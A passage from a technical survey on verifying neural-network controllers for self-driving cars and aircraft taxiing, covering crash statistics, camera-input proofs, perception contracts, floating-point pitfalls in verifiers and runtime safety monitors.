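| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Same urban areas and years, without motorways | All police-reportable crashes | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Same urban areas and years, without motorways | Non-fatal injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) |

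Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

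These intervals account for chance variation but not for differences in how the two groups' crashes are reported. Companies had to report even slight contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of them. That judgement is subjective, although the team counted the "maybe" cases against the driverless cars.

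Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the effect using crashes from several companies that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Fewer people are hurt when cars travel empty, but this is not evidence that the software drives better. Empty cars also cannot explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds.

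Waymo's results also vary by location. Teoh and colleagues found that it had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but it had only two crashes there, too few to support a conclusion. The human benchmark also varies, and by Waymo's own figures, human drivers have 0.39 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved most of its driving to Phoenix could therefore appear safer without any change in its software, unless the benchmark was adjusted for the new mix of cities.

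Even 50 million miles provide little evidence about rare events or conditions. Teoh and colleagues recorded no fatal Waymo crashes over that distance. The human rate in their data predicts about 1.1, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of recording none. Showing a rate lower than the human one with 95% confidence would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and nobody outside the company knows how many miles its cars drove on wet roads, so the study cannot give a crash rate for them.

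A crash record also tests the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and remote staff. It does not test the bridging assumption separately, because a car can stop much later than the model predicts without hitting anything if the road ahead is clear. Engineers can learn more about the proof by recording the model error at every stop. If the braking fleet logged three million representative, independent stops and the real distance never exceeded the model's by 4 m or more, they could claim with 95% confidence that an error that large occurs on fewer than one stop in a million.

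### Miles driven by older software

A fleet's crash record applies to the software that was driving at the time, which may no longer be in use. Waymo kept developing its technology throughout the period Teoh and colleagues studied. Its crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the difference could be due to chance.

Suppose a company changed its software every month and counted only the miles driven by the current version. At Waymo's 2024 pace, each version would drive about 3.3 million miles. Human drivers would have about five injury crashes over that distance, so at most one such crash would be statistical evidence that the version was safer. Gathering evidence about deaths would take more than three years at that pace, and by then the company would have changed its software about 40 times.

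If an update changes only a car's back-seat screen, there is no need to discard all the miles driven before it. But retraining a network can change all of its weights, and a correction for wet cobblestones may alter the car's braking on dry asphalt. Unlike a programmer who edits a few lines, the engineers cannot tell from the changed weights which situations the update affects.

They can instead run both versions on recorded inputs. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the failure rate of the old version and $q$ the proportion of stops on which the two versions give different commands. If identical commands lead to identical results, the new version can fail more often only on stops where the commands differ, so

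$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + q$$

If the old version's record supports a failure rate below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, the new version's rate can be bounded by comparing the two. If they give the same commands on 29,956 randomly chosen stops, we can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than one stop in 10,000. The new version's failure rate is then below two in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence.

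The comparison has to cover each whole stop, because once one command differs, the car's later speed and position also differ, and the recorded inputs are no longer the ones the new version would have received. The engineers can count every stop with a differing command towards $q$, which is safe but pessimistic. If a retrained network brakes slightly differently on nearly every stop, $q$ is close to 1 and the old record provides almost no evidence about the new network, even if the new network is better. The engineers then have to either collect new miles or show that the differences are harmless, for instance by proving that the new commands still stop the modelled car within 36 m.

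## Networks whose input is a camera image

The braking network has so far received the distance to the obstacle as a number. Suppose it now receives a camera picture and has to estimate the distance itself. A closed-loop proof must then cover every picture the camera could take at each distance. If $s$ is the state of the car and $\xi$ stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as sunlight, rain and the colour of the obstacle, the picture is

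$$o = h(s, \xi)$$

Newton's laws describe how the car moves, but no equation gives $h$ for a real road. Engineers therefore replace the camera with something simpler in the proof. The proof applies to the real car only if the replacement allows for every network output that the real camera could produce.

### Pictures of a runway

A common test case is TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the ground. It takes a picture from a camera on the aircraft and estimates two numbers: the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$, which is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. In one version, a simple rule then sets the steering angle:

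$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

If the controller received $p$ and $\theta$ directly, the input set for a proof would be two ranges of numbers. For a controller that receives images, someone would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

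Most verification research has avoided this problem by starting from known pictures and letting each pixel vary slightly, as in the contest queries that allow a change of 1/255. That range is far too small to cover realistic changes such as a skid mark, which can turn a few pixels from light to dark, or a half-metre movement of the aircraft, which shifts the painted lines. Most of the pictures it allows differ from the original by faint static that has little to do with lighting or position. If engineers widen the range enough to include the skid mark, they also include pictures with heavy static across the whole runway, and the network will probably fail on some of those.

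### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a second network to draw the pictures. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator draws pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from the training pictures. The construction has five steps:

1. Collect pictures from 10,000 random positions and headings in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, and reduce each to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the input size of a small version of TaxiNet.
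2. Train a generator that takes $p$, $\theta$ and two extra numbers, called latent variables. These are meant to account for differences between pictures with the same $p$ and $\theta$, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
3. Train a plainer network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original design.
4. Connect the plainer generator to TaxiNet. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 and outputs a steering angle.
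5. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, compute the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each, and work out which cells the aircraft can reach next.

The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If the error is below 10°, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards.

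All of this concerns pictures that the generator can draw. The obvious bridging assumption is that it can draw every picture the real camera can take, but the proof needs less than that. It uses only the range of steering angles in each cell. If $[a_c, b_c]$ is that range for cell $c$, and $u(o)$ is the angle that the real picture $o$ produces, the proof carries over when

$$a_c \le u(o) \le b_c$$

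for every picture the camera can take from a position in $c$, provided that the equations for the aircraft's motion are also right. A picture that the generator could never draw is harmless if it leads to a steering angle within the range. This condition is easy to test on an aircraft that carries accurate positioning equipment, because each frame either satisfies it or does not.

Katz and colleagues instead measured how far each training picture was from the nearest picture the generator could produce, a measure they call recall. On their scale, a distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changes from black to white, or that all 128 pixels change by about 9% of that range. Recall exposed a failure in another generator they had trained, which seemed to produce only the stretches of runway between the centreline dashes. The verifier could not have exposed this failure. A generator that produces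 fewer kinds of picture leaves fewer cases to check, so a worse generator can make the proof easier.

However, Katz and colleagues calculated the distances on the pictures used for training, so the result does not show how well the generator covers new ones. A small distance also does not guarantee a similar steering angle without a Lipschitz bound on TaxiNet. As a more direct check, they compared TaxiNet's estimates on simulator and generated pictures and found similar errors. Nine simulated runs with each kind of picture also followed similar paths. All the training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and they left other weather and times of day for later work.

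They also adjusted the generator after seeing their first verification results. It often drew flawed pictures when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they narrowed each range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. Removing impossible pictures is reasonable, and they report that recall did not fall significantly. But the cut discards 36% of the combinations of latent values, and if any of those produce realistic pictures, the proof no longer covers them.

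### A table of error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left pictures out of the proof altogether. They studied a larger TaxiNet, with 24 layers and colour pictures of 360 × 200 pixels. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures from their industrial partner, and counted its answers. For heading, the counts give these rates:

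| True heading | Pictures | Estimated as left | Estimated as straight | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These rates replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and chance. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random from the tables, the controller sets a turn, and the aircraft moves to a new class. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35° off course. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

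The final probabilities depend on the number of steps, but those for the first two steps can be calculated from the tables. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead receives an unnecessary turn command 39% of the time. It has about a 1% chance of exceeding the heading limit on its second command. The model is coarse because it treats any two consecutive turns in the same direction from straight ahead as exceeding the limit, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting how a real aircraft would behave.

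A zero in such a table can correspond to a nonzero error rate. In tests on 398 pictures taken from far left of the centreline, the network never estimated that the aircraft was on the right. By the calculation for failure-free tests, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.75%. In the model, an aircraft at the far left and pointing straight ahead has a 0.8% chance of leaving the taxiway on the next step. Replacing the zero with 0.75% would raise that chance to about 1.3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but they left out the transitions they had not observed, and the computation could not go beyond four steps in two hours. They also write that the network does not mistake left for right in its position estimates, although their full table records eight such mistakes.

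Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, handle these uncertainties more carefully, for a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and give each bin a range of detection rates instead of a single rate. The range allows for the limited number of pictures, and they then widen it because the detection rate may differ between the near and far ends of a bin. In a test with a made-up detector whose true rates they knew, the resulting range of safety probabilities contained the true one at every bin width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. They estimate how much to widen each range by fitting a smooth curve to the data, so they need the bridging assumption that the real rate varies within a bin no more than the curve does, which is much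 like a Lipschitz bound.

An error-rate table also assumes that the rates stay the same in use. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that their analysis requires the distribution of pictures never to change and the test pictures to be independent samples from it. Their only evidence for this is the data set, which they describe as representative, and they leave a wide variety of environmental conditions for later work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how sensitive the rates can be. Its network estimates the position of a simulated car on a track 1.8 units long. Adding moderate random noise to one picture increased the network's error from 0.01 units to 0.25 units, or 14% of the track.

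### Errors that come in runs

A single missed frame rarely matters to a braking car, because the next frame arrives a twentieth of a second later. Ten missed frames in a row at 20 m/s mean that the car travels 10 m before it reacts, which is more than twice the 4 m margin in the proof. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in 1% of frames. The chance that it misses ten particular frames in a row depends on how the misses are distributed:

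| How the misses occur | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| Every frame has an independent 1% chance of a miss | 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| It rains 10% of the time, and only then does each frame have a 10% chance of a miss | 1 in $10^{11}$ |
| After one miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 0.39% |
| Dirt blocks the lens 1% of the time, and every frame is then a miss | 1% |

In the second row, the misses are independent while the weather stays the same, but mixing two kinds of weather alone makes ten misses in a row a billion times more likely. In the third row, a car would have about 28 runs of ten or more misses per hour of driving, compared with one in roughly $10^{15}$ hours if the misses were independent.

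A test set of separate, shuffled pictures gives the same 1% miss rate in all four cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Engineers need many separate, continuous recordings, because an hour of video at 20 frames a second contains 72,000 frames but may include only one rain shower.

The Markov chain of Păsăreanu and colleagues corresponds to the first row of the table because it draws a new error at every step, regardless of the last one. Wider ranges for the error rates, as in the method of Cleaveland and colleagues, do not account for the dependence between successive errors. A range of 0.5% to 1.5% may well contain the average miss rate, but the rate just after a miss could be 90%.

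The same assumption of independence affects a safeguard in the taxiing study. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on the network's internal activity that rejects pictures the network is likely to get wrong. The check rejected 17.9% of the pictures, and the network's heading estimates were right for 76% of the rest, compared with 70% of all pictures. When the check rejects a picture, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of rejections. If rejections are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.6%. But if low sun on the lens caused the first rejection, the next picture will show the same sun, and the system will give up far more often than the model predicts.

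Simulated driving confirms that the length of the gaps between detections matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle that its perception system sometimes fails to detect. The share of simulations without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, then stayed flat. Gap length had a much larger effect. A developer who raised the detection rate from 80% to 95% of frames without shortening the longest gaps might therefore improve safety very little.

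*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, treats the step from single frames to sequences as a claim that needs its own evidence. In its example, a car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. Rain or snow makes the network misplace the vehicle in several consecutive frames, so the car miscalculates the vehicle's speed and turns into its path. The safety case needs a formula that bounds the probability of such a sequence of errors in terms of the errors in single frames. The formula has to differ between wet and dry weather because precipitation makes the errors correlated across frames.

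Proofs that use a generator avoid the problem in another way. The verifier of Katz and colleagues allows for the worst-case picture at every step, so the proof covers even ten bad pictures in a row, as long as each one leads to a steering angle within the range for its cell. The proof therefore needs no assumption about independence, but the verifier may fail to prove a system safe because of a sequence of pictures that would almost never occur.

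### Perception contracts

Engineers can also bound the network's error directly. A perception contract states how wrong the estimate may be in each true state. Let $\hat s(s,\xi)$ be the network's estimate in state $s$ under conditions $\xi$, and let $M(s)$ be the set of estimates that the contract allows. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies the idea to automatic aircraft landing, requires two things of a contract:

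1. **Conformance:** $\hat s(s,\xi)$ lies in $M(s)$ for every state and every condition in a stated range.
2. **Correctness:** the system is safe whenever all its estimates lie in $M(s)$.

If both requirements hold, the real system is safe within the stated range. The first is the bridging assumption. The second involves no images, so a verifier can prove it with the same methods as for any other controller.

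Suppose the braking car starts full braking when the estimated distance falls to 40 m. If the network overestimates the distance by a fraction $r$, the car starts to brake at a true distance of $40/(1+r)$ metres. It needs 36 m to stop in the model, so it can tolerate any overestimate below 11.1%. The engineers can calculate this limit before they take any pictures. If they find that the network overestimates by at most 5%, the car starts to brake at 38.1 m or more. That leaves 2.1 m of the original 4 m margin for errors in the model of the tyres and brakes, and for the metre the car may travel before the next frame arrives.

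The definition seems circular because the contract has to hold only in states that the system can reach, and those states depend on the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* resolves this by starting from a rough set that is certain to contain every reachable state. For the braking car, that could be every distance up to 60 m and every speed up to 20 m/s, even though the car will never encounter most of those combinations.

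Engineers usually fit the contract to data. They compare the network's estimates with the true state in many pictures, then draw a boundary that contains the errors. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), earlier researchers did this for lane keeping and automatic landing. One of their contracts consisted of several linear pieces, and its developers used program analysis to prove that any car that satisfied it was safe. The paper's method also uses a contract while the system runs, to infer which states could have produced the current estimate and choose an action for the riskiest one. If the contract allows an error of 5% of the true distance, a braking car that estimates 40 m would act as if the obstacle were 38.1 m away.

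If the fitted 5% contract then holds on 2,995 new, independent pictures, the calculation for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that fewer than one picture in 1,000 violates it. At 20 frames a second, that still allows a violation every 50 seconds on average, so a useful test has to check whole runs rather than single frames.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use conformal prediction to bound perception error. The simplest way to cover a whole run is to divide the accepted failure probability among its steps. For a 95% guarantee over 320 steps (16 seconds at 20 frames a second), each step could fail with a probability of only 0.016%, and a finite bound would require at least 6,399 calibration runs. Treating each run as one example, as Hsu and Tsukamoto do, requires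 only 19, but a single bound for the whole run has to be wide enough for its worst moment. Geng and colleagues instead divide the states into regions and give each its own bound, because perception error varies with the state. Cameras blur at high speed, for example, and laser sensors can receive stray reflections at certain angles. An optimisation program chooses the regions to make the resulting proof as tight as possible. In both case studies, a simulated car on a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser sensor, the sets of states the car might reach were much smaller than with bounds that depend only on time.

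### Checking a contract in new conditions

Peper and colleagues write that nobody had investigated perception contracts or similar models of perception under visual conditions that differ from those in the original data. Their method checks an error-rate model in a new environment. They start with a range for each error rate, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, and a proof that the system is safe for every combination of rates in those ranges. They then collect new data and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie in the old ranges. If the probability is high, the old proof probably still applies.

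In a simulated test, a vehicle had to reach a waypoint whose position it could estimate only roughly. The method gave 65% to 78% confidence that the model still applied in four environments with unchanged errors, and 0% in ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates. The separation is clear, but the test was easy, because the vehicle already failed in half its runs under the mildest of the ten shifts. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they were not certain whether those environments still fitted the model, but engineers would need the method most in such cases.

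The confidence figures are also medians over states, so the model may fit far worse in up to half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states had too little new data for a reliable figure, but their theorem applies to a more conservative method. A braking car whose error rates match the model at most distances could still hit the obstacle because of its error rates at 40 m.

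### Larger replacements for the camera

More recent work has extended the generator approach to colour pictures and more complicated scenes. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Cai, Fan and Bak, notes that the taxiing study had reduced colour pictures of 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 values, to 128 values. The paper introduces a harder test, in which a car uses its camera to brake for a stationary obstacle, and divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Its verifier could not decide 38% of the cells, even with greyscale pictures.

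Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all of these cells and then moved on to colour:

| Replacement for the camera | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a proven failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
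| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grey GAN took 1,043 GPU hours. The colour run had used 550 GPU hours when it was reported, and the verifier had yet to examine almost all of the undecided cells.

The colour world model differs from a GAN mainly in its latent variables. A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so engineers cannot tell which weather is covered by a proof for every value between −0.8 and 0.8. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) raises the related objection that designers of generative networks choose latent variables to produce varied pictures, while a verifier needs a small set of physically realistic ones. A deterministic model avoids this by drawing one picture for each state, but it then leaves out variation in lighting. Akinwande and colleagues make each latent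 variable a physical quantity with a stated range, which engineers can compare with the operational design domain. The model still leaves out any condition that has no latent variable, such as snow on the road.

The world model also produces more faithful images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its colour images scored 0.82 against new simulator frames, compared with 0.49 for a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. The better average makes the proof more relevant but does not limit how differently the network could react to the worst image. Akinwande and colleagues cite findings that failures in other world models also occur on real robots. This is a good reason to search such models for failures, but much weaker evidence that a system with no failures in the model will have none in reality.

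Verifiability can also conflict with accuracy, so engineers who choose the network with more safety proofs may be choosing the less accurate one. For the colour results, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original perception network with a simpler one that was easier to verify. In a separate comparison, the simpler network had an average distance error of 0.38 m, while a larger network of the original type had an error of 0.17 m. In about ten hours of processor time, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with the larger one.

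### Tests outside the simulator

Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world models on pictures from a driving simulator, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the models to a real camera. Katz and colleagues also used simulator pictures. Peper and colleagues tested their methods in simulation, as did Cleaveland and colleagues. These results support guarantees about simulated cameras. A real camera is also subject to dirt, glare and vibration, and it records scenes that the simulator's designers did not draw.

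Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) come closer to a physical test in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. They studied a quadcopter's vision system and learned an inverse contract from data, which takes the system's estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used this set landed the quadcopter safely on a pad, while one that ignored it failed. The comparison shows that the contract was useful, but it does not establish the stated probability, because a quadcopter can land safely even when the true value is outside the set.

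Engineers would test the guarantee by recording the true state independently of the camera and checking the bridging assumption at every frame. For the taxiing proof, they could drive an aircraft along a real runway, track its position accurately by satellite, and compare each steering angle with the range for its cell. If 299 independent runs in conditions representative of real use produced no angle outside its range, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs violate the assumption.

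## The deployed system: computer arithmetic and runtime monitoring

The runway test would check the steering angles that the aircraft's own computer produces. The proof is about a function of real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer evaluates exactly. Relying on the proof therefore requires another bridging assumption, that the program on board gives nearly the same outputs as the function in the proof.

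### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Near $10^{16}$ the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so the computer has to round $10^{16}+1$, and it rounds to $10^{16}$. The order of a sum then changes the answer:

$$(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}=0, \qquad (10^{16}-10^{16})+1=1$$

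The exact answer is 1 in both cases. In single precision, which many networks use, the same thing happens from about 16.8 million upwards.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and the software library. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small processors, whose results may arrive in a different order each time, so two runs on the same input can give slightly different outputs.

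The difference is usually tiny. For $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, added in any order, the rounding error is to a close approximation at most

$$(n-1)\,u\sum_i |x_i|$$

where $u$ is about $6\times10^{-8}$ in single precision and $10^{-16}$ in double precision. A sum of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1 can be wrong by at most 0.06 in single precision. For the three numbers above, the formula allows an error of about 4.4 even in double precision, because the two large numbers cancel and leave only a small one. A network with moderate weights therefore behaves much the same on any computer, and a proof with some margin can absorb the difference. A network with huge weights that cancel may behave quite differently on two computers.

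### Compression and preprocessing

Engineers often shrink a network before installing it, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves each weight by up to 0.004. A unit with 100 inputs of size 1 can then be off by 0.4. The compressed network $g$ is a different function from the original $f$. It needs its own proof, or a proof that the two stay close:

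$$|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

A verifier can try to bound the difference between the original and compressed networks' outputs by treating the two as one large network that outputs the difference. If the bound is $\varepsilon$ and the original proof has a margin greater than $\varepsilon$, the proof carries over to the compressed network.

Compressing a network to use whole numbers can also remove the ordering problem. Whole numbers add up exactly in any order unless the total grows too large to store, so the network gives the same answer on every correct processor.

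Software that prepares the inputs can do more damage than rounding. Suppose the braking network was trained on distances divided by 100, so that 40 m became 0.4. If the software in the car divides by 80 instead, a distance of 32 m becomes 0.4, and the network starts full braking at 32 m. The modelled car needs 36 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though the theorem about the network remains true.

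### Verifiers tested on deployed networks

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the exact function. It is practically sound if every such property is also true of every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers handle their own rounding errors carefully, but only to bound the exact function.

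To test the second claim, the researchers altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its answers depended on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition. The altered networks labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. One of them scored 0.11% on a GPU when the software processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it used batches of ten.

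They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, giving each configuration four of these tests. A configuration failed a test if it certified pictures that the deployed network could misclassify. All ten failed the test in which the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions, as well as a test that depended on a rare order of addition. Six also failed a third test. None of the eight environments that the researchers tried used the rare order, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because engineers can seldom list every order that a complex system might use.

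These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary verified networks often misbehave. The result matters most to a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust, since a proof about the exact function could miss a hidden fault. Jia and Rinard had already used numerical error to refute robustness claims, but their method worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions.

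Szász and colleagues explain that if a program always adds in the same order, the verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding. They prove that no such guarantee exists in general for a program whose order varies, and they suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable. A verifier could instead widen its bounds at every unit using the any-order formula above. That would cover all orders at a known precision, but the bounds would grow looser with each layer, and the formula does not apply to libraries that replace the sum with a different algorithm.

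### One definition for the proof and the program

Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to an exchange format and give the exported file to a verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how each conversion can change the network. For example, an exporter that records the operations of a single run can miss a branch that the run did not take. A mistake in padding, the values added around the border of an image, may cause no visible error, but the verifier's certificate then applies to a computation that nobody intended.

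TorchLean combines these steps in Lean, a proof assistant similar to the one used for the vancomycin proof. It uses a single definition of the network both to run it and to prove things about it. Lean can interpret that definition with exact real numbers or with a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic. George and colleagues have proved that, for the basic operations, the bit-level model gives the exact result, rounded, provided that no number overflows or becomes invalid.

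TorchLean can also use results from outside verifiers without trusting them. The verifier supplies a certificate containing the intermediate bounds of its proof, and Lean checks that these bounds imply the conclusion. For a simple digit classifier, checking took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per picture, and Lean certified 318 of 360 pictures.

The present limits are considerable:

- On 30 queries about a small image network, the best methods inside Lean proved 6, while an outside verifier reported 13. The outside results become TorchLean proofs only after Lean has checked their certificates.
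- The Lean runs on those queries used the computer's built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's proof checker cannot reason about.
- The bit-level arithmetic is slow. One stage of training a controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean.
- Nobody has proved that the GPU programs match their definitions. TorchLean records the match as an explicit assumption.

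Engineers can test that last assumption by running the deployed program and the reference definition on the same inputs. If the outputs agree within the proof's margin on 2,995 independent inputs, the calculation for failure-free tests supports the claim that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs. The test should use the car's own computer, library and batch size, because the altered digit networks could have passed on one setup and failed on another.

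### Checking the motion against the proved model

Even if the program matches the proof exactly, safety still depends on the proof's assumptions about tyres, brakes and roads. A runtime monitor can help, but it has to detect trouble while a safe action is still available. The simplest monitor would watch the safety property itself, and its alarm would come too late, at the moment of collision. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can sometimes stop and recover from an error, whereas a physical machine cannot go back in time.

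ModelPlex, an earlier method by the same two researchers, derives such a monitor from a safety proof. The proof concerns a model that repeats a round of control and motion, and it uses an invariant $J$, a condition with three properties:

1. $J$ holds at the start.
2. If $J$ holds before a round, it holds afterwards.
3. Whenever $J$ holds, the machine is safe.

The monitor checks whether the model could have gone from one measurement to the next in one round. If it could, $J$ still holds and the proof still applies to the real machine. A theorem prover turns this check into arithmetic in advance, so the car only has to evaluate a formula.

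For the braking car, a stop from 20 m/s within 36 m requires a deceleration of about 5.6 m/s². During full braking, two speed readings taken $\tau$ seconds apart must therefore satisfy

$$v_{\text{next}} \le v - 5.6\,\tau$$

After 0.1 seconds, the speed should have fallen from 20 m/s to 19.44 m/s or less. A reading of 19.7 m/s means the car is decelerating at only 3 m/s², which the model does not allow, so the monitor raises an alarm.

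An older design called Simplex also switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one when a monitor raises an alarm. Unlike Simplex, ModelPlex has monitors that come with a proof of correctness and check the machine's motion as well as the controller's commands, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

Measurement error complicates the check. If the speed sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s, the change between two readings can differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.2 m/s even when the car is working correctly. At 20 readings a second, a monitor that compares only successive readings could therefore accept an unexplained change of 4 m/s every second. A car that should brake at 5.6 m/s² could brake at 1.6 m/s² and pass every check. Mitsch and Platzer solve this by keeping track of the range of true values consistent with all the readings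 so far. A monitor that does this would always detect the same fault within three readings.

Both versions assume that the sensor's error never exceeds the stated amount. A monitor therefore relies on one bridging assumption to test another, but the accuracy of a speed sensor is much easier to establish than the grip of every road.

### A neural driver on a simulated highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, show what such a monitor protects. They modelled a car that follows another on a single lane and proved, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that it never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts. The proof allows the reaction time and braking strength to vary within limits. Its central condition is that the following car would stop in time if both cars braked now:

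$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} + L < x' + \frac{v'^2}{2B}$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are the position and speed of the following car, $x'$ and $v'$ are those of the car in front, and $L$ is the length of a car. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the following car brakes at its weakest guaranteed deceleration, $b$, and the car in front brakes at its strongest, $B$. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with $b$ at 5 m/s² and $B$ at 8 m/s², the following car needs 40 m to stop and the car in front needs 25 m, so the gap has to exceed 15 m plus a car length. The full condition adds the distance travelled before the controller next reacts.

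A neural network then drove the car in a simulator by choosing between braking, holding speed and accelerating. It had learned to drive in traffic where the car in front rarely braked hard. When the researchers made the car in front brake in an emergency and limited the network's car to its weakest permitted braking, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Every run started from a state in which, according to the proof, a crash is avoidable. The researchers repeated the experiment with a monitor that checked each command and braked whenever the network chose an unsafe one. The car did not crash in any of 1,000 runs, which supports a crash rate below 0.3% under those conditions.

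The same condition can serve as the specification for a proof about the network. If the network's choice satisfies the monitor in every state that the invariant allows, the car needs no runtime check on the network's commands. The researchers included more emergency braking in the training of a second, smaller network. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of inputs where its choice was unsafe. Runs that started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the ordinary simulator. This is strong evidence for keeping the monitor, because the test runs had not revealed these failures.

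The experiment gives much less support to the other half of ModelPlex, the check that the world behaves like the model. The simulator deviated from the proved model so often that the full check would have switched off one of the protective methods in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. The zero crash rate shows that the monitor can correct a bad driver when the brakes and the other car behave as expected.

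A mismatch also doesn't show which side is wrong. In the simulations, 221 of the crashes happened even when the car braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The simulator had calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. In a real car, the same alarm could mean worn brakes or a faulty sensor, which call for different responses.

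### Inputs that resemble past data

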